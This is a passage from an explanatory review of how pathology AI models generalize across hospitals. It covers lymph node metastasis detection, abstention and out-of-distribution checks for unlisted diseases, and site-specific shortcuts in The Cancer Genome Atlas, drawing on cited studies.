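- P(Y | X), the label that a given image receives, depends on local rules. The New York team counted isolated tumor cells as positive, while cancer staging rules count a node that contains nothing else as negative.
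- P(X | Y), the range of images that share a label, was wider in New York, where "metastasis" included deposits that chemotherapy had shrunk and scarred.

Treated patients did cause trouble. Among the lymph node slides that even the New York model got wrong, 12 showed the effects of chemotherapy.

Frozen sections probably mattered too. When a surgeon needs an answer during an operation, the laboratory freezes the node for slicing instead of embedding it in wax, which leaves ice crystals and crushed cells. The New York collection included such slides. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of transfer learning for enhancing tumor classification*, trained models on frozen sentinel nodes from a hospital in Seoul. With all 157 local training slides, the model pretrained on CAMELYON16 reached an AUC of 0.886 on other slides from that hospital and 0.804 at a second Korean hospital, so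 frozen sections are difficult even for models trained on them. Campanella and colleagues give a single AUC for the whole lymph node test set, so we can't tell how many of the 20 points came from frozen tissue. A developer could fairly say that a tool built for wax-embedded slides was never meant to read frozen ones.

Wrong labels explain very little of the CAMELYON16 model's drop in performance. When pathologists reviewed the New York model's errors, they found 21 slides that the records called positive but that contained no tumor, often because it was in a different section of the tissue. If a quarter of the test slides were labeled positive, those 21 would have lowered the CAMELYON16 model's AUC by only about 0.01. Correcting the labels raised the New York model's AUC from 0.965 to 0.989, but the corrected figure overstates its performance. The pathologists looked mainly at slides where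 the model and the records disagreed, so nearly every correction was bound to help the model.

The comparison was also weaker than it could have been. The researchers wrote their own version of a winning CAMELYON16 method, using a different network and leaving out hard negative mining, in which developers collect a first model's false alarms and train again with more of them. That step might well have helped on unfamiliar tissue. Their version scored 0.930 on the Dutch test, slightly above the original method's 0.925 but well below the competition's best result of 0.994. The New York model had about 25 times as many training slides, including some from outside hospitals. The experiment therefore changed the amount of data, its variety, the training method and the curation at once.

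Two of the researchers had co-founded Paige.AI, a pathology AI company, and the hospital had a financial interest in it. A finding that small public datasets are inadequate benefits owners of large private archives, so the result is worth replicating, though the conflict of interest is not grounds to dismiss it. The team released 130 of its lymph node slides, and the CAMELYON16 model scored about as badly on those, with an AUC of 0.737.

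### Public slides that did generalize

Lu and colleagues saw a much smaller drop with the same family of public slides. They trained their attention model on CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17 together (899 slides), using only slide-level diagnoses as labels. The average AUC was 0.953 on held-out public slides and 0.940 on 133 slides from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a drop of about one point, compared with 20 in New York.

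Performance also held up on the other tasks. The AUC for distinguishing three kidney cancers fell from 0.991 on public slides to 0.972 on slides from Boston, while the AUC for distinguishing two lung cancers rose from 0.956 to 0.975. Both tasks are easier than searching a lymph node for cancer, because every slide contained cancer and the model only had to name the type.

So a model trained on a few hundred public slides does not always fall by 20 points. But the Boston test was much easier than the New York one. Lu and colleagues sampled cases at random from the hospital's archive, then excluded damaged slides and slides with heavy markings over the tissue. Half of the lymph node slides were positive. Their training set was also more varied than the 270 CAMELYON16 slides. It came from five hospitals instead of two and included some slides with isolated tumor cells.

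Lu and colleagues also showed that some losses are easy to fix. They rescanned the Boston lung slides on a machine that recorded 0.328 thousandths of a millimeter per pixel, compared with about 0.5 in most of the training images. Cells therefore appeared about 50% larger in the new images, and the AUC fell to 0.910. Rescaling the images to match the training data brought it back to 0.965 without retraining, though this fix depends on someone noticing the mismatch.

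Another algorithm, LYNA, was trained on the same 270 CAMELYON16 slides as the model that failed in New York. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports that LYNA reached an AUC of 99% on the CAMELYON16 test and that poor staining, air bubbles and similar artifacts did not affect it. Its developers also tested it on 108 slides from an independent laboratory with a different scanner. Those slides came from only 20 patients, too few to represent the range of cases in New York, but LYNA's results suggest that the training method accounts for part of the difference between the two models' performance.

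### Same armpit, different operation

Even slides from a nearby hospital can cause problems. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) tested a model that researchers in Nijmegen had trained on slides from all five Dutch hospitals in CAMELYON, with random changes to color, brightness and blur to make it more robust. They tested it at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden on sentinel lymph nodes, the kind in the training data, and on nodes from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon removes as many armpit nodes as possible, often after finding cancer in a sentinel node.

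The evaluation used slide-level AUC, with the highest score anywhere on a slide as that slide's score, and the FROC score (free-response receiver operating characteristic), which also measures whether the model finds each metastasis. For FROC, the model marks suspicious spots and gives each a confidence. Lowering the confidence cutoff finds more metastases but also adds false detections on clean slides. The FROC score is the average share of metastases found at the six cutoffs that allow an average of 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false detections per clean slide. A model that found 60%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of metastases at those cutoffs would score 0.80.

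The AUC and the FROC score can lead to different conclusions about a model. If a slide has one large metastasis and five small ones, finding the large one is enough for the AUC, but the FROC score counts all six. A clean slide with 35 false detections counts the same toward the AUC as a clean slide with one, if the highest detection score on each is the same.

| Test slides | AUC, original model | FROC, original model | AUC, after local retraining | FROC, after local retraining |
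|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (129) | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.981 | 0.825 |
| Linköping sentinel nodes (51) | 0.929 | 0.744 | 0.972 | 0.774 |
| Linköping axillary dissections (17) | 0.898 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.758 |

The original model found on average only half of the metastases in the axillary nodes at the allowed false-detection rates. Its FROC score fell from 0.838 to 0.503, the only drop that was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The axillary test had just seven positive slides, and the 95% confidence interval for its FROC score ran from 0.201 to 0.911, so a drop is credible but its size is very uncertain.

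The sentinel node result seems to depend on case mix. Invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer whose cells tend to spread singly or in thin lines instead of clumps, made up about 12% of the positive slides in the CAMELYON16 test and about 33% in the Linköping tests. When Jarkman and colleagues removed the lobular cases, the model's FROC score on the local sentinel nodes rose to 0.844, slightly above its 0.820 on CAMELYON16 without lobular cases. The hospital's staining and scanners may therefore have mattered less than its patients' tumor types, although the sentinel test had only six lobular slides.

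Lobular cancer didn't explain the axillary result, because without those cases the FROC score was still only 0.594 and remained significantly different from the CAMELYON16 score (p = 0.045). The researchers attribute the result to the fact that many patients who have an axillary dissection have already had surgery in the same armpit. Healing leaves dead fat and a reaction to foreign material such as stitches, and the model mistook both for cancer.

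Those false alarms were most obvious on tissue without cancer. The original model marked 9,088 suspicious spots on 259 slides of cancer-free axillary nodes from 24 patients, or about 35 per slide. A pathologist would have to dismiss every one, and would probably stop using the tool.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* reports a more successful case, in which an algorithm built to find breast and colon cancer in lymph nodes missed no positive slides of sentinel nodes from patients with early cervical cancer. The study was a small proof of principle, and sensitivity alone doesn't show how many false alarms a pathologist would have to review.

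### Retraining on local slides

Jarkman and colleagues then retrained the model on the CAMELYON data plus 118 slides from their own hospital, 30 of them from axillary dissections. A pathology resident outlined the tumors in the added slides by hand. They also used hard negative mining, which Campanella and colleagues had skipped.

After retraining, false detections on the 259 clean slides dropped from 9,088 to 327, or about 1.3 per slide. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is probably too good, because the retrained model had probably learned from other slides of many of the same patients. The team excluded 33 of these patients' slides because other parts of the study had already used them. That is also the number of clean axillary slides in the set that the team split into training, validation and test portions.

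After retraining, the AUC on axillary nodes reached 1.000, the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.019). That AUC was calculated from seven positive and ten negative slides, which form 70 pairs, and the original model had misranked about seven of those pairs. The retrained model's FROC score on slides from CAMELYON17 fell slightly, from 0.967 to 0.910. Tuning a model to one laboratory can reduce its accuracy elsewhere, so hospitals that each retrain the same tool may end up with tools of different accuracy.

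Even after retraining, the model labeled 18 of 43 clean test slides as containing a small metastasis. It didn't label any positive slide as clean, and it found one small metastasis that the pathologists had missed. Jarkman and colleagues suggest using such a model to move probable cancers to the front of the queue.

Pretraining on curated data can still help when local slides are scarce. When Kim and colleagues had only six frozen slides from the Seoul hospital to train on, a model pretrained on CAMELYON16 reached an AUC of 0.874 there, compared with 0.724 for one pretrained on ordinary photographs. The CAMELYON16 model scored only 0.667 at the second hospital, which had supplied no training slides. With all 157 Seoul slides, the two models did about equally well.

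### Clearly visible tumors that a model missed

A more recent example comes from skin cancer surgery, where a team took some care not to clean its data. In Mohs surgery, the surgeon removes a thin layer of skin, examines frozen sections of it while the patient waits, and repeats this until no tumor remains at the edges. If the surgeon mistakes a slide with tumor for a clear one, the operation may end with cancer still in the skin.

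Villiamsson, Fornstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, collected 995 Mohs slides at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. They checked that the tissue and staining were adequately preserved, but kept slides with folds, freezing damage, uneven staining, and benign look-alikes such as scars and hair follicles. They built their model on top of a foundation model and trained it using only slide-level diagnoses. Then they tested it on slides from Helsinki and from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, one of the two hospitals that supplied slides for CAMELYON16.

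| Test slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg (228) | 99.1% | 93.9% | 0.998 |
| Helsinki (80) | 87.8% | 92.3% | 0.949 |
| Nijmegen (316) | 80.7% | 99.0% | 0.919 |

The model missed one tumor in Gothenburg and 22 of 114 in Nijmegen. An expert reviewed the 22 and found that six were very small, but the other 16 were clearly visible. In Helsinki, the missed tumors tended to be tiny and hidden in scars or folds, where even an expert had trouble finding them. Villiamsson and colleagues suggest that the scanner, the way the laboratory cut the tissue or the age of the glass slides might explain the Nijmegen misses, though the slides were generally well preserved. They didn't test any of these explanations.

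The model could reach 92% accuracy on the Nijmegen slides while missing one cancer in five, because nearly two-thirds of the slides had no tumor and it correctly classified almost all of those. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide here, although the paper describes the external results as "robust generalizability" on the basis of accuracy of 90% or more at both outside hospitals.

This failure is hard to blame on an overly clean dataset, since the Gothenburg slides included most of the imperfections of routine slides. But they all came from one hospital and one scanner. Variation between laboratories seems to matter separately from variation within one, and leaving artifacts in the dataset provides only variation within a laboratory.

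The model also flagged cancer too rarely in Nijmegen, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity than in Gothenburg. In Campanella and colleagues' prostate test, by contrast, outside slides mostly produced extra false alarms. Lowering the cutoff in Nijmegen would catch some of the missed tumors but cause more false alarms. It wouldn't restore the Gothenburg performance, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also fell from 0.998 to 0.919. To choose a new cutoff, the hospital would first need a set of its own slides with reliable diagnoses.

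## What happens when the tissue shows something that no label covers?

Retraining on local slides or moving a cutoff can help a model find a disease that its developers trained it to find, but not one that is missing from the label set. A pathologist who sees something unfamiliar can order stains, show the slide to a colleague, or write that the diagnosis is uncertain. A classifier still returns one of its labels, and the percentage attached to it may look ordinary.

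### How a lymphoma gets the wrong name

Suppose developers train a model on lymph nodes with three labels: reactive node (swollen from infection or irritation, but harmless), metastatic carcinoma and metastatic melanoma. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each label. A softmax, the same function that produces attention weights, then converts the scores into percentages. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score s and divides each result by the total:

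p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Now the model receives an image of a lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, and its raw scores are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Label | Raw score | e to that power | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive node | 2.0 | 7.39 | 78.6% |
| Metastatic carcinoma | 0.5 | 1.65 | 17.5% |
| Metastatic melanoma | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3.9% |

The model has no "none of these" option, so its three percentages add up to 100 whatever is on the slide. If a laboratory acted on the top answer, a patient with cancer would be told that the swelling was harmless. The second answer would also be wrong, and might lead doctors to look for a tumor in another organ.

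The percentages depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Subtracting 5 from each score gives −3.0, −4.5 and −6.0 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because the factor e^(−5) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Three very low scores might have been a hint that the tissue matched none of the labels, but the percentages after the softmax don't show how low the scores were.

Developers can instead score each label separately with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the results don't have to add up to 100%. The lower set of scores then becomes 4.7%, 1.1% and 0.2%, which a developer could treat as "none of these". But this works only if unfamiliar tissue produces low raw scores, and training on three kinds of tissue doesn't guarantee that for a fourth. A lymphoma and a reactive node can both be packed with small immune cells, so a lymphoma might well score high for "reactive".

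### How narrow the usual lists are

Many published models offer only two answers, including many of those for fine-needle samples from the pancreas. A doctor draws loose cells out of a mass through the needle, and a specialist examines them on a slide. *What Are Computer‐Assisted Methods Achieving in Fine‐Needle Aspiration Cytology of the Pancreas?* (Mirzan and Dina, 2026) lists 22 models for this work, and 14 of them had the task of telling malignant from benign.

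Laboratories use more categories than positive and negative. In one reviewed study, by Khozeymeh and colleagues, samples from 58 of 115 patients were positive and 27 were negative. The other 30 (26%) fitted neither category cleanly. Of these, 16 were neoplastic (a growth, though not a clear-cut cancer), 7 were atypical, 3 were suspicious and 4 allowed no diagnosis.

In the review, models that judge single images had a pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 92%. Mirzan and Dina warn that these figures are probably inflated because many of the datasets contained a disproportionate number of definite cases. When researchers tested atypical cases, accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues' model was 94% accurate overall but classified 26 of 33 atypical images correctly (79%). Momeni-Boroujeni and colleagues' model made no errors on definite cases but was 77% accurate on atypical ones.

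Datasets with narrow labels also tend to use preselected regions. In 8 of the 10 studies behind the pooled figures, people chose the fields of view by hand. Developers seldom included lymphoma, metastases from other organs or acinar cell carcinoma (a rare cancer of the pancreas's enzyme-producing cells), and some deliberately excluded them.

Testing a model at a second institution doesn't expose this problem if that institution's test data has the same gaps. Gonzalez, Nejat and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of externally validated machine learning models based on histopathology images*, looked for breast cancer models that researchers had tested on independent data, and found only 10 studies among 2,011 records. All three models for detecting cancer only predicted whether invasive cancer was present. Another model reached 99.75% accuracy at separating benign from malignant images in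 BreakHis, a public set covering eight kinds of breast lesion, four benign and four malignant. Those eight don't include lymphoma in the breast or melanoma that has spread there, so the score doesn't measure how the model would handle either.

Another of the ten studies had a model choose between usual ductal hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth, and ductal carcinoma in situ. The model reached an AUC of 0.918 on outside cases. Its options did not include atypical ductal hyperplasia, which lies between the two and which Hernandez and colleagues found very hard for models.

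A short list of labels can suit a narrow question. When a surgeon removes a sentinel node from a woman with breast cancer, the main question is whether the cancer has reached the node, and a model needs only two labels to answer it. But someone has to check that each slide suits that question, and the obvious way to do that is to look at the slide, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

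### Four answers for two hundred skin diseases

A developer can also make the list of labels complete by making the labels broad. More than 500 distinct skin conditions exist, but Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2020), in *Tailored for Real-World*, trained a system to sort skin specimens into four classes. Basaloid covers growths like basal cell carcinoma, squamous covers growths of the skin's flatter surface cells, and melanocytic covers growths of pigment cells. "Other" covers everything else, including inflammation and normal skin. The test slides included more than 200 diagnoses, and each diagnosis fit one of the four classes.

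However, a correct answer gives little information. An ordinary mole and an invasive melanoma are both melanocytic, so the system cannot distinguish between them. Ianni and colleagues present the system as a way to direct work, for example by sending melanocytic specimens to a specialist early, and state that it doesn't make diagnoses.

Their test was unusually close to routine work. They developed the system on 5,070 slides from one laboratory in Ohio, of which 3,070 represented common diagnoses and 2,000 came from consecutive cases over less than a week. They then tested it on 13,537 slides from three other laboratories, each of which used a different brand of scanner and scanned every slide from a series of consecutive cases. Nobody removed any test slides, even smudged, blurred or empty ones. The system classified 78% of specimens correctly.

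That means more than one in five were wrong or unanswered, so the researchers added abstention, where the model gives no answer if its confidence is low and a person handles the case. They ran the final network 30 times on each slide, switching off a random 70% of its units each time, averaged the scores, and used the highest average as the confidence score. They chose three cutoffs using only the Ohio slides, aiming for 90%, 95% and 98% accuracy there, and applied them unchanged elsewhere. The last three columns below show the researchers' percentages as counts.

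| Accuracy in Ohio | Accuracy in the other three laboratories | Answered, per 1,000 specimens | Wrong answers | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 810 | 138 | 190 |
| 95% | 94% | 460 | 28 | 540 |
| 98% | 98% | 200 | 4 | 800 |

The loosest cutoff was meant to allow errors in 10% of answers but allowed 17%. The two stricter cutoffs kept their accuracy almost exactly, which is a real achievement on unselected slides from three laboratories, but they left most of the specimens unanswered. At the strictest setting, 80% of specimens get no answer, and the other 20% still need a pathologist to turn a word like "basaloid" into a diagnosis.

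Before testing, the team used about 520 slides from each of the three laboratories to adjust the final network. The results therefore show the system's performance after calibration at each site, and a new customer would have to supply slides with known diagnoses for this step. The team included researchers at Proscia, a company that sells pathology software, and at all four laboratories that supplied slides.

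Separately, 3–6% of specimens went unclassified because the network that searches for suspicious areas found none. That network depended heavily on an earlier step that adjusts each image to resemble the Ohio slides. In specimens from one laboratory, it found a region 98% of the time with the adjustment but only 76% without it.

Ianni and colleagues also criticize the evidence for Campanella and colleagues' prostate model, whose only outputs were "cancer" and "no cancer." Between 4% and 16% of prostate needle biopsies contain high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, an abnormal growth inside the glands that can mimic cancer. The model had to assign this growth to one of its two categories, but the 2019 paper did not show how it handled such cases.

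### Low confidence and unfamiliar tissue

Abstention works well when a case lies between two listed answers, because the scores for both are then similar. An unlisted disease is an out-of-distribution case, meaning that the training data contained no cases of its kind, and its scores need not be similar. In the lymphoma example, the scores were 78.6% and 17.5%, which looks like a fairly clear decision.

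Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, measured how often a model abstains on tissue that none of its labels covers. Their model had two labels, adenocarcinoma (a cancer that forms glands) and squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer. They ran it 30 times with random units switched off, used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty, and set the uncertainty cutoffs on training data alone.

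This worked on ordinary lung cancers. In an outside collection, accuracy was 85.3% across all patients and 97.5% among those with high-confidence answers. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, the corresponding figures were 94.1% and 100%. Depending on the amount of training data, the models gave high-confidence answers for 66% to 100% of patients in the first collection and 71% to 95% at Mayo.

The researchers then tested the model on 4,015 tumors from other organs that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so both of its possible answers were wrong. The model's confidence was low on 78.5% of them. It labeled the other 862 with high confidence, 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma. Abstaining on low-confidence cases caught most of the unlisted tumors, but a laboratory could not rely on it to catch any particular one.

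A tumor can also have a cell type the model was trained to recognize but come from a different organ. Dolezal and colleagues tested the lung model on 2,456 adenocarcinomas from the breast, colon, prostate and other organs. It gave high-confidence answers on 1,458 of them, and 95.2% of those answers were "adenocarcinoma". They count this as a success, which it is as a test of recognizing cell type. But cancers of the colon and breast often spread to the lungs. If those slides had come from lung biopsies, more than half of the 2,456 would have received a confident answer that a doctor could easily read as lung cancer. A pathologist would use the patient's history and further stains to work out where the tumor started.

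*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens, 2020) tested the lymphoma example on models trained to tell normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases. The test was whether the models were more uncertain about lymphoma than about lymph node tissue like that in their training data. A network with several separate output stages did best, with an AUC of 0.917. Switching off random units reached 0.883, and combining several separately trained networks reached 0.868.

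In a later study led by Linmans on diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a common type of lymphoma, the best model reached only 0.81. At that level, a cutoff strict enough to catch nearly every lymphoma would also hold back many ordinary nodes.

### A shortlist with a guaranteed error rate

TRUECAM is a more elaborate attempt to make a lung cancer classifier decline cases it can't handle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*. The system wraps around an existing model and uses different methods for difficult cases and unfamiliar ones.

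For difficult cases, it uses conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a shortlist. The researchers set aside 100 patients with known diagnoses and scored each as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly on that patient. They sorted the scores from lowest to highest and, for a 5% error rate, took the 96th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70, the shortlist for a new patient includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A patient at 90% adenocarcinoma and 10% squamous gets one label, while a patient at 60% and 40% gets both, which counts as abstention and sends the case to a pathologist.

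The correct diagnosis is mathematically guaranteed to be on the shortlist for at least 95% of new patients, on average, if they come from the same population as the 100. This holds even for a poor model, which will produce more shortlists with both labels.

In a trial on 89 patients, the plain classifier made 14 errors. With TRUECAM, it made fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15 patients (17%). This is a much better trade-off between errors and abstentions than in the skin study, though the task was easier because every patient had one of two cancers.

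The guarantee doesn't hold for an unlisted disease, because the shortlist can only include diagnoses the model has labels for. With a cutoff of 0.30, the lymphoma in the example above would get a shortlist containing only "reactive node". Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by mixing lung cancers with an equal number of cases that had no correct label. If the shortlist included the correct diagnosis for 95% of the lung cancers and none of the other cases, it would be right for 47.5% of cases overall. The measured figure was 47.7%.

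TRUECAM therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar tissue. Ordinary training can cause a problem called feature collapse, in which the network gives very different images nearly identical internal descriptions, so that an unfamiliar tissue ends up among the familiar ones. To limit this, the researchers constrained the network to preserve distances. If x₁ and x₂ are two images and h(x₁) and h(x₂) are the network's descriptions of them, training has to satisfy

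L₁ × distance(x₁, x₂) ≤ distance(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L₂ × distance(x₁, x₂)

where L₁ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and L₂ is a fixed number above 1. Images that start far apart then stay reasonably far apart. They also replaced the last layer with one based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows as a new case gets further from the training cases.

TRUECAM also discards tiles that look much the same in both cancers, such as scar tissue, dead tissue and inflamed lung. This removed two-thirds of the training tiles and improved accuracy by about 3% on one collection and 8% on another. The program selects regions without an expert and applies the same selection method to every new slide, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of hand-drawn outlines.

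Zhang and colleagues tested the check for unfamiliar tissue on 218 slides of normal lung from patients with lung cancer. Neither label fits a slide without cancer, but without the check, the models could still assign one. To catch 98% of these slides, the check also had to reject 13.1% of the lung cancers and send them back to the pathologist.

Normal lung is a sensible test, but it isn't an unlisted disease. The preprint of the same work, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), reports a test on 698 slides of cancers from four other parts of the body: bladder, adrenal gland, eye and uterus. Most of the patients had bladder cancer, which the researchers included because its aggressive forms can look very similar to lung cancer. To catch 99% of these slides, the model had to reject 39% of the lung cancers. The target for normal lung differed by a percentage point,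 which could explain some of the gap between the two rejection rates, but 39% is probably closer to the share of lung cancers that model would have to reject to guard against unlisted tumors.

Both figures come from a small, specialized network. When the team applied TRUECAM to two foundation models, which provide better image features, the AUC for separating the four foreign cancers from lung cancer rose from 0.949 to 0.967 and 0.984. The best warning signal for the small network was how evenly the probabilities were split between the two labels, but for the foundation models it was distance from the training data, which is a more direct measure of unfamiliarity.

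Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a cutoff chosen using known foreign cases may not work for unexpected ones. A disease that resembles lung cancer more closely than bladder cancer does would be harder to catch. They added a correction that makes the system abstain more often as the share of foreign cases grows. They haven't yet tested how pathologists would use the system or handle the cases on which it abstains.

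### Looking for anything out of the ordinary

A developer can train a model to recognize the common findings and flag everything else, instead of adding a warning to a classifier. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to stomach and colon biopsies, where the ten most common findings make up about 90% of cases and 56 other diseases share the remaining 10%. Examples of the ten are easy to collect, but to get 200 slides of the other diseases, the team had to take 74 from archives going back as far as 2000.

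The researchers trained separate models for stomach and colon on common findings, such as normal tissue, chronic gastritis (long-lasting inflammation of the stomach lining) and benign polyps. They excluded rare stomach diseases from training, so for contrast they used 2,901 slides from other organs, including the prostate, kidney, liver, lung and breast. In this method, called outlier exposure, the model learns to separate ordinary stomach tissue from the other slides. The researchers assumed that it would also separate ordinary stomach tissue from a stomach lymphoma or any other rare disease.

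Each tile gets a score for how unusual it looks, and the slide's score is the average of its most unusual 10% of tiles. That rule suits biopsies, which are small. A lesion that covered 0.17% of the tissue, like the atypical breast lesions discussed earlier, would make up less than 2% of the tiles in that average and could easily go unnoticed.

On slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, the AUC for separating rare from common findings was 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon, although the training included no rare diseases of either organ. Malignant tumors, including lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from the skin, scored highest of all the disease groups. Some of the rare tumors may have been less unfamiliar to the model than they seem, since the contrast slides included diseased tissue and five of the stomach cases were breast metastases.

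The model failed to recognize pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration of the bowel lining, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria along the surface. It also did poorly on collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two kinds of inflammation that can cause long-lasting diarrhea while leaving the bowel looking almost normal. Dippel and colleagues point out that pathologists find these changes difficult too and need special stains for spirochaetosis and both kinds of colitis. Some other changes affect the arrangement of the glands, which a single tile is too small to show.

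Artifacts from slide preparation also raised the scores. A tile with an artifact scored higher than an ordinary tile about 81% of the time in the colon and 76% in the stomach, compared with about 90% and 91% for tiles with real disease. The researchers conclude that artifacts did not have a major influence on the results. That may be true for their slides, but a laboratory with more folds and pen marks could get more false alarms.

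Without retraining, the AUC was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon on slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner. But the team had removed slides with a kind of tearing specific to the Munich laboratory and matched the severity of bowel inflammation to the Berlin cases, so the true loss from moving to another hospital could be larger.

How much work the tool saves depends on how many ordinary biopsies it can clear without missing a rare disease. The table shows the share of Berlin biopsies with common findings that the model could clear at three levels of caution.

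| Rare findings the model must catch | Stomach | Colon | Colon, ignoring the two missed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

In the colon, six of the 100 rare slides, three with pseudomelanosis and three with spirochaetosis, account for most of the difference. Ignoring them raises the share from about 4% to 22%. Ignoring pseudomelanosis is reasonable because it is a harmless discoloration. It is less clear that a laboratory can ignore spirochaetosis, an infection, just because it is hard to see, since a pathologist who has the slide and knows the patient's symptoms might order the stain that shows it.

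In *AI in medicine*, a press release from LMU Munich, Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, estimated that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. That roughly matches the stomach figure and the colon figure that excludes the two conditions, but not the 4% for the colon as a whole.

Even the cutoffs in the 100% row could miss rare diseases in practice. The researchers chose them using the scores of the same rare slides, but a laboratory would have to choose its cutoff beforehand. With only 100 rare slides per organ, even a perfect result would be compatible with missing about 3% of rare diseases.

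Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 colon biopsies, 100 of them with rare findings, and accepts the 95% setting. The model clears 344 of the 900 common cases and 5 of the rare ones. The pathologist reads the other 651, and nobody reviews the 5 missed cases unless those patients return because of symptoms. A laboratory that won't accept those misses has to go back to reading nearly every biopsy.

A biopsy that the detector clears still needs a diagnosis, because the common findings include bacterial gastritis, which may need antibiotics, and low-grade adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The detector can't tell these from normal tissue because it only flags unusual slides. Dippel and colleagues propose pairing it with a conventional classifier that would name the common findings, but they didn't test that combination.

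## What misleading cues do models learn from cleaned or unevenly collected slides?

A model can also go wrong on a disease it was trained to recognize because of something else on the slide. One cause is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. For example, pathologists often dot ink on the glass beside a tumor, and a model trained on scans of those slides can score well by finding the ink. The other cause is a gap, material missing from the dataset that the model therefore never learned to ignore. If the developers remove every inked slide, nobody knows how the model will react to one from a laboratory.

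### Recognizing the hospital

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public collection of tumor data that includes more than 20,000 slide images of 24 tumor types. Hundreds of institutions supplied the tissue. The collection pairs slides with genetic data and patient outcomes, so many teams have used it to train models that predict mutations or survival from an ordinary stained slide.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide, using data from more than 3,000 patients across six cancer types. The average AUC for telling one hospital's slides from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for the most common kidney cancer. A second network, given clinical data about the patients instead of images, averaged only 0.623,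 so differences between the hospitals' patients can't explain much of the first network's performance.

Developers often try to remove differences in staining and scanning with stain normalization, which recolors every image to match a reference. The network still recognized the hospital with an average AUC above 0.85 after every normalization method the team tried. Normalization reduced some of the color differences but barely changed texture (how each pixel relates to its neighbors), which differed between hospitals even more than color did.

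Recognizing a slide's hospital becomes a harmful shortcut only when hospitals also differ in what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose hospital A sends 100 slides, 80 of them from tumors with a certain mutation, and hospital B sends 100 slides, 20 of them with the mutation. A model that detects no sign of the mutation, but scores every slide from A above every slide from B, has an AUC of 0.80. Of the 10,000 pairs of one mutated and one unmutated tumor, 6,400 match a mutated tumor from A with an unmutated one from B, and the model ranks those correctly. Another 3,200 pairs come from a single hospital and count as ties, worth half each. The model ranks the other 400 incorrectly. On slides from a new hospital C, it would do no better than chance.

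If the developers split the patients at random, hospitals A and B both appear in the training and test sets, and the paper reports 0.80. Howard and colleagues measured how often something like this happens. They divided the patients into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. They did this once with each hospital's patients spread across the groups and once with each hospital's patients kept in a single group.

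| What the model predicted | AUC, hospitals spread across groups | AUC, each hospital in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

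Models could predict 56 of the 58 features tested when the training and test sets shared hospitals. When the two sets came from different hospitals, AUC fell for 51 of those 56, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average drop in AUC across all 58 features was 0.069.

Performance held up for features that pathologists can see for themselves. The AUC hardly changed for separating lobular from ductal breast cancer, for hormone receptors in breast cancer, or for tumor grade (how abnormal the cells look) in kidney and in head and neck cancers. It also held up for some mutations, including *TP53* in three of the cancers. The hospital shortcut therefore did the most damage where the tissue contained little real information about the answer. That is mildly reassuring for ordinary diagnosis, but the problem would be at its worst in a dataset whose cancers came from one hospital and whose normal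 tissue came from another.

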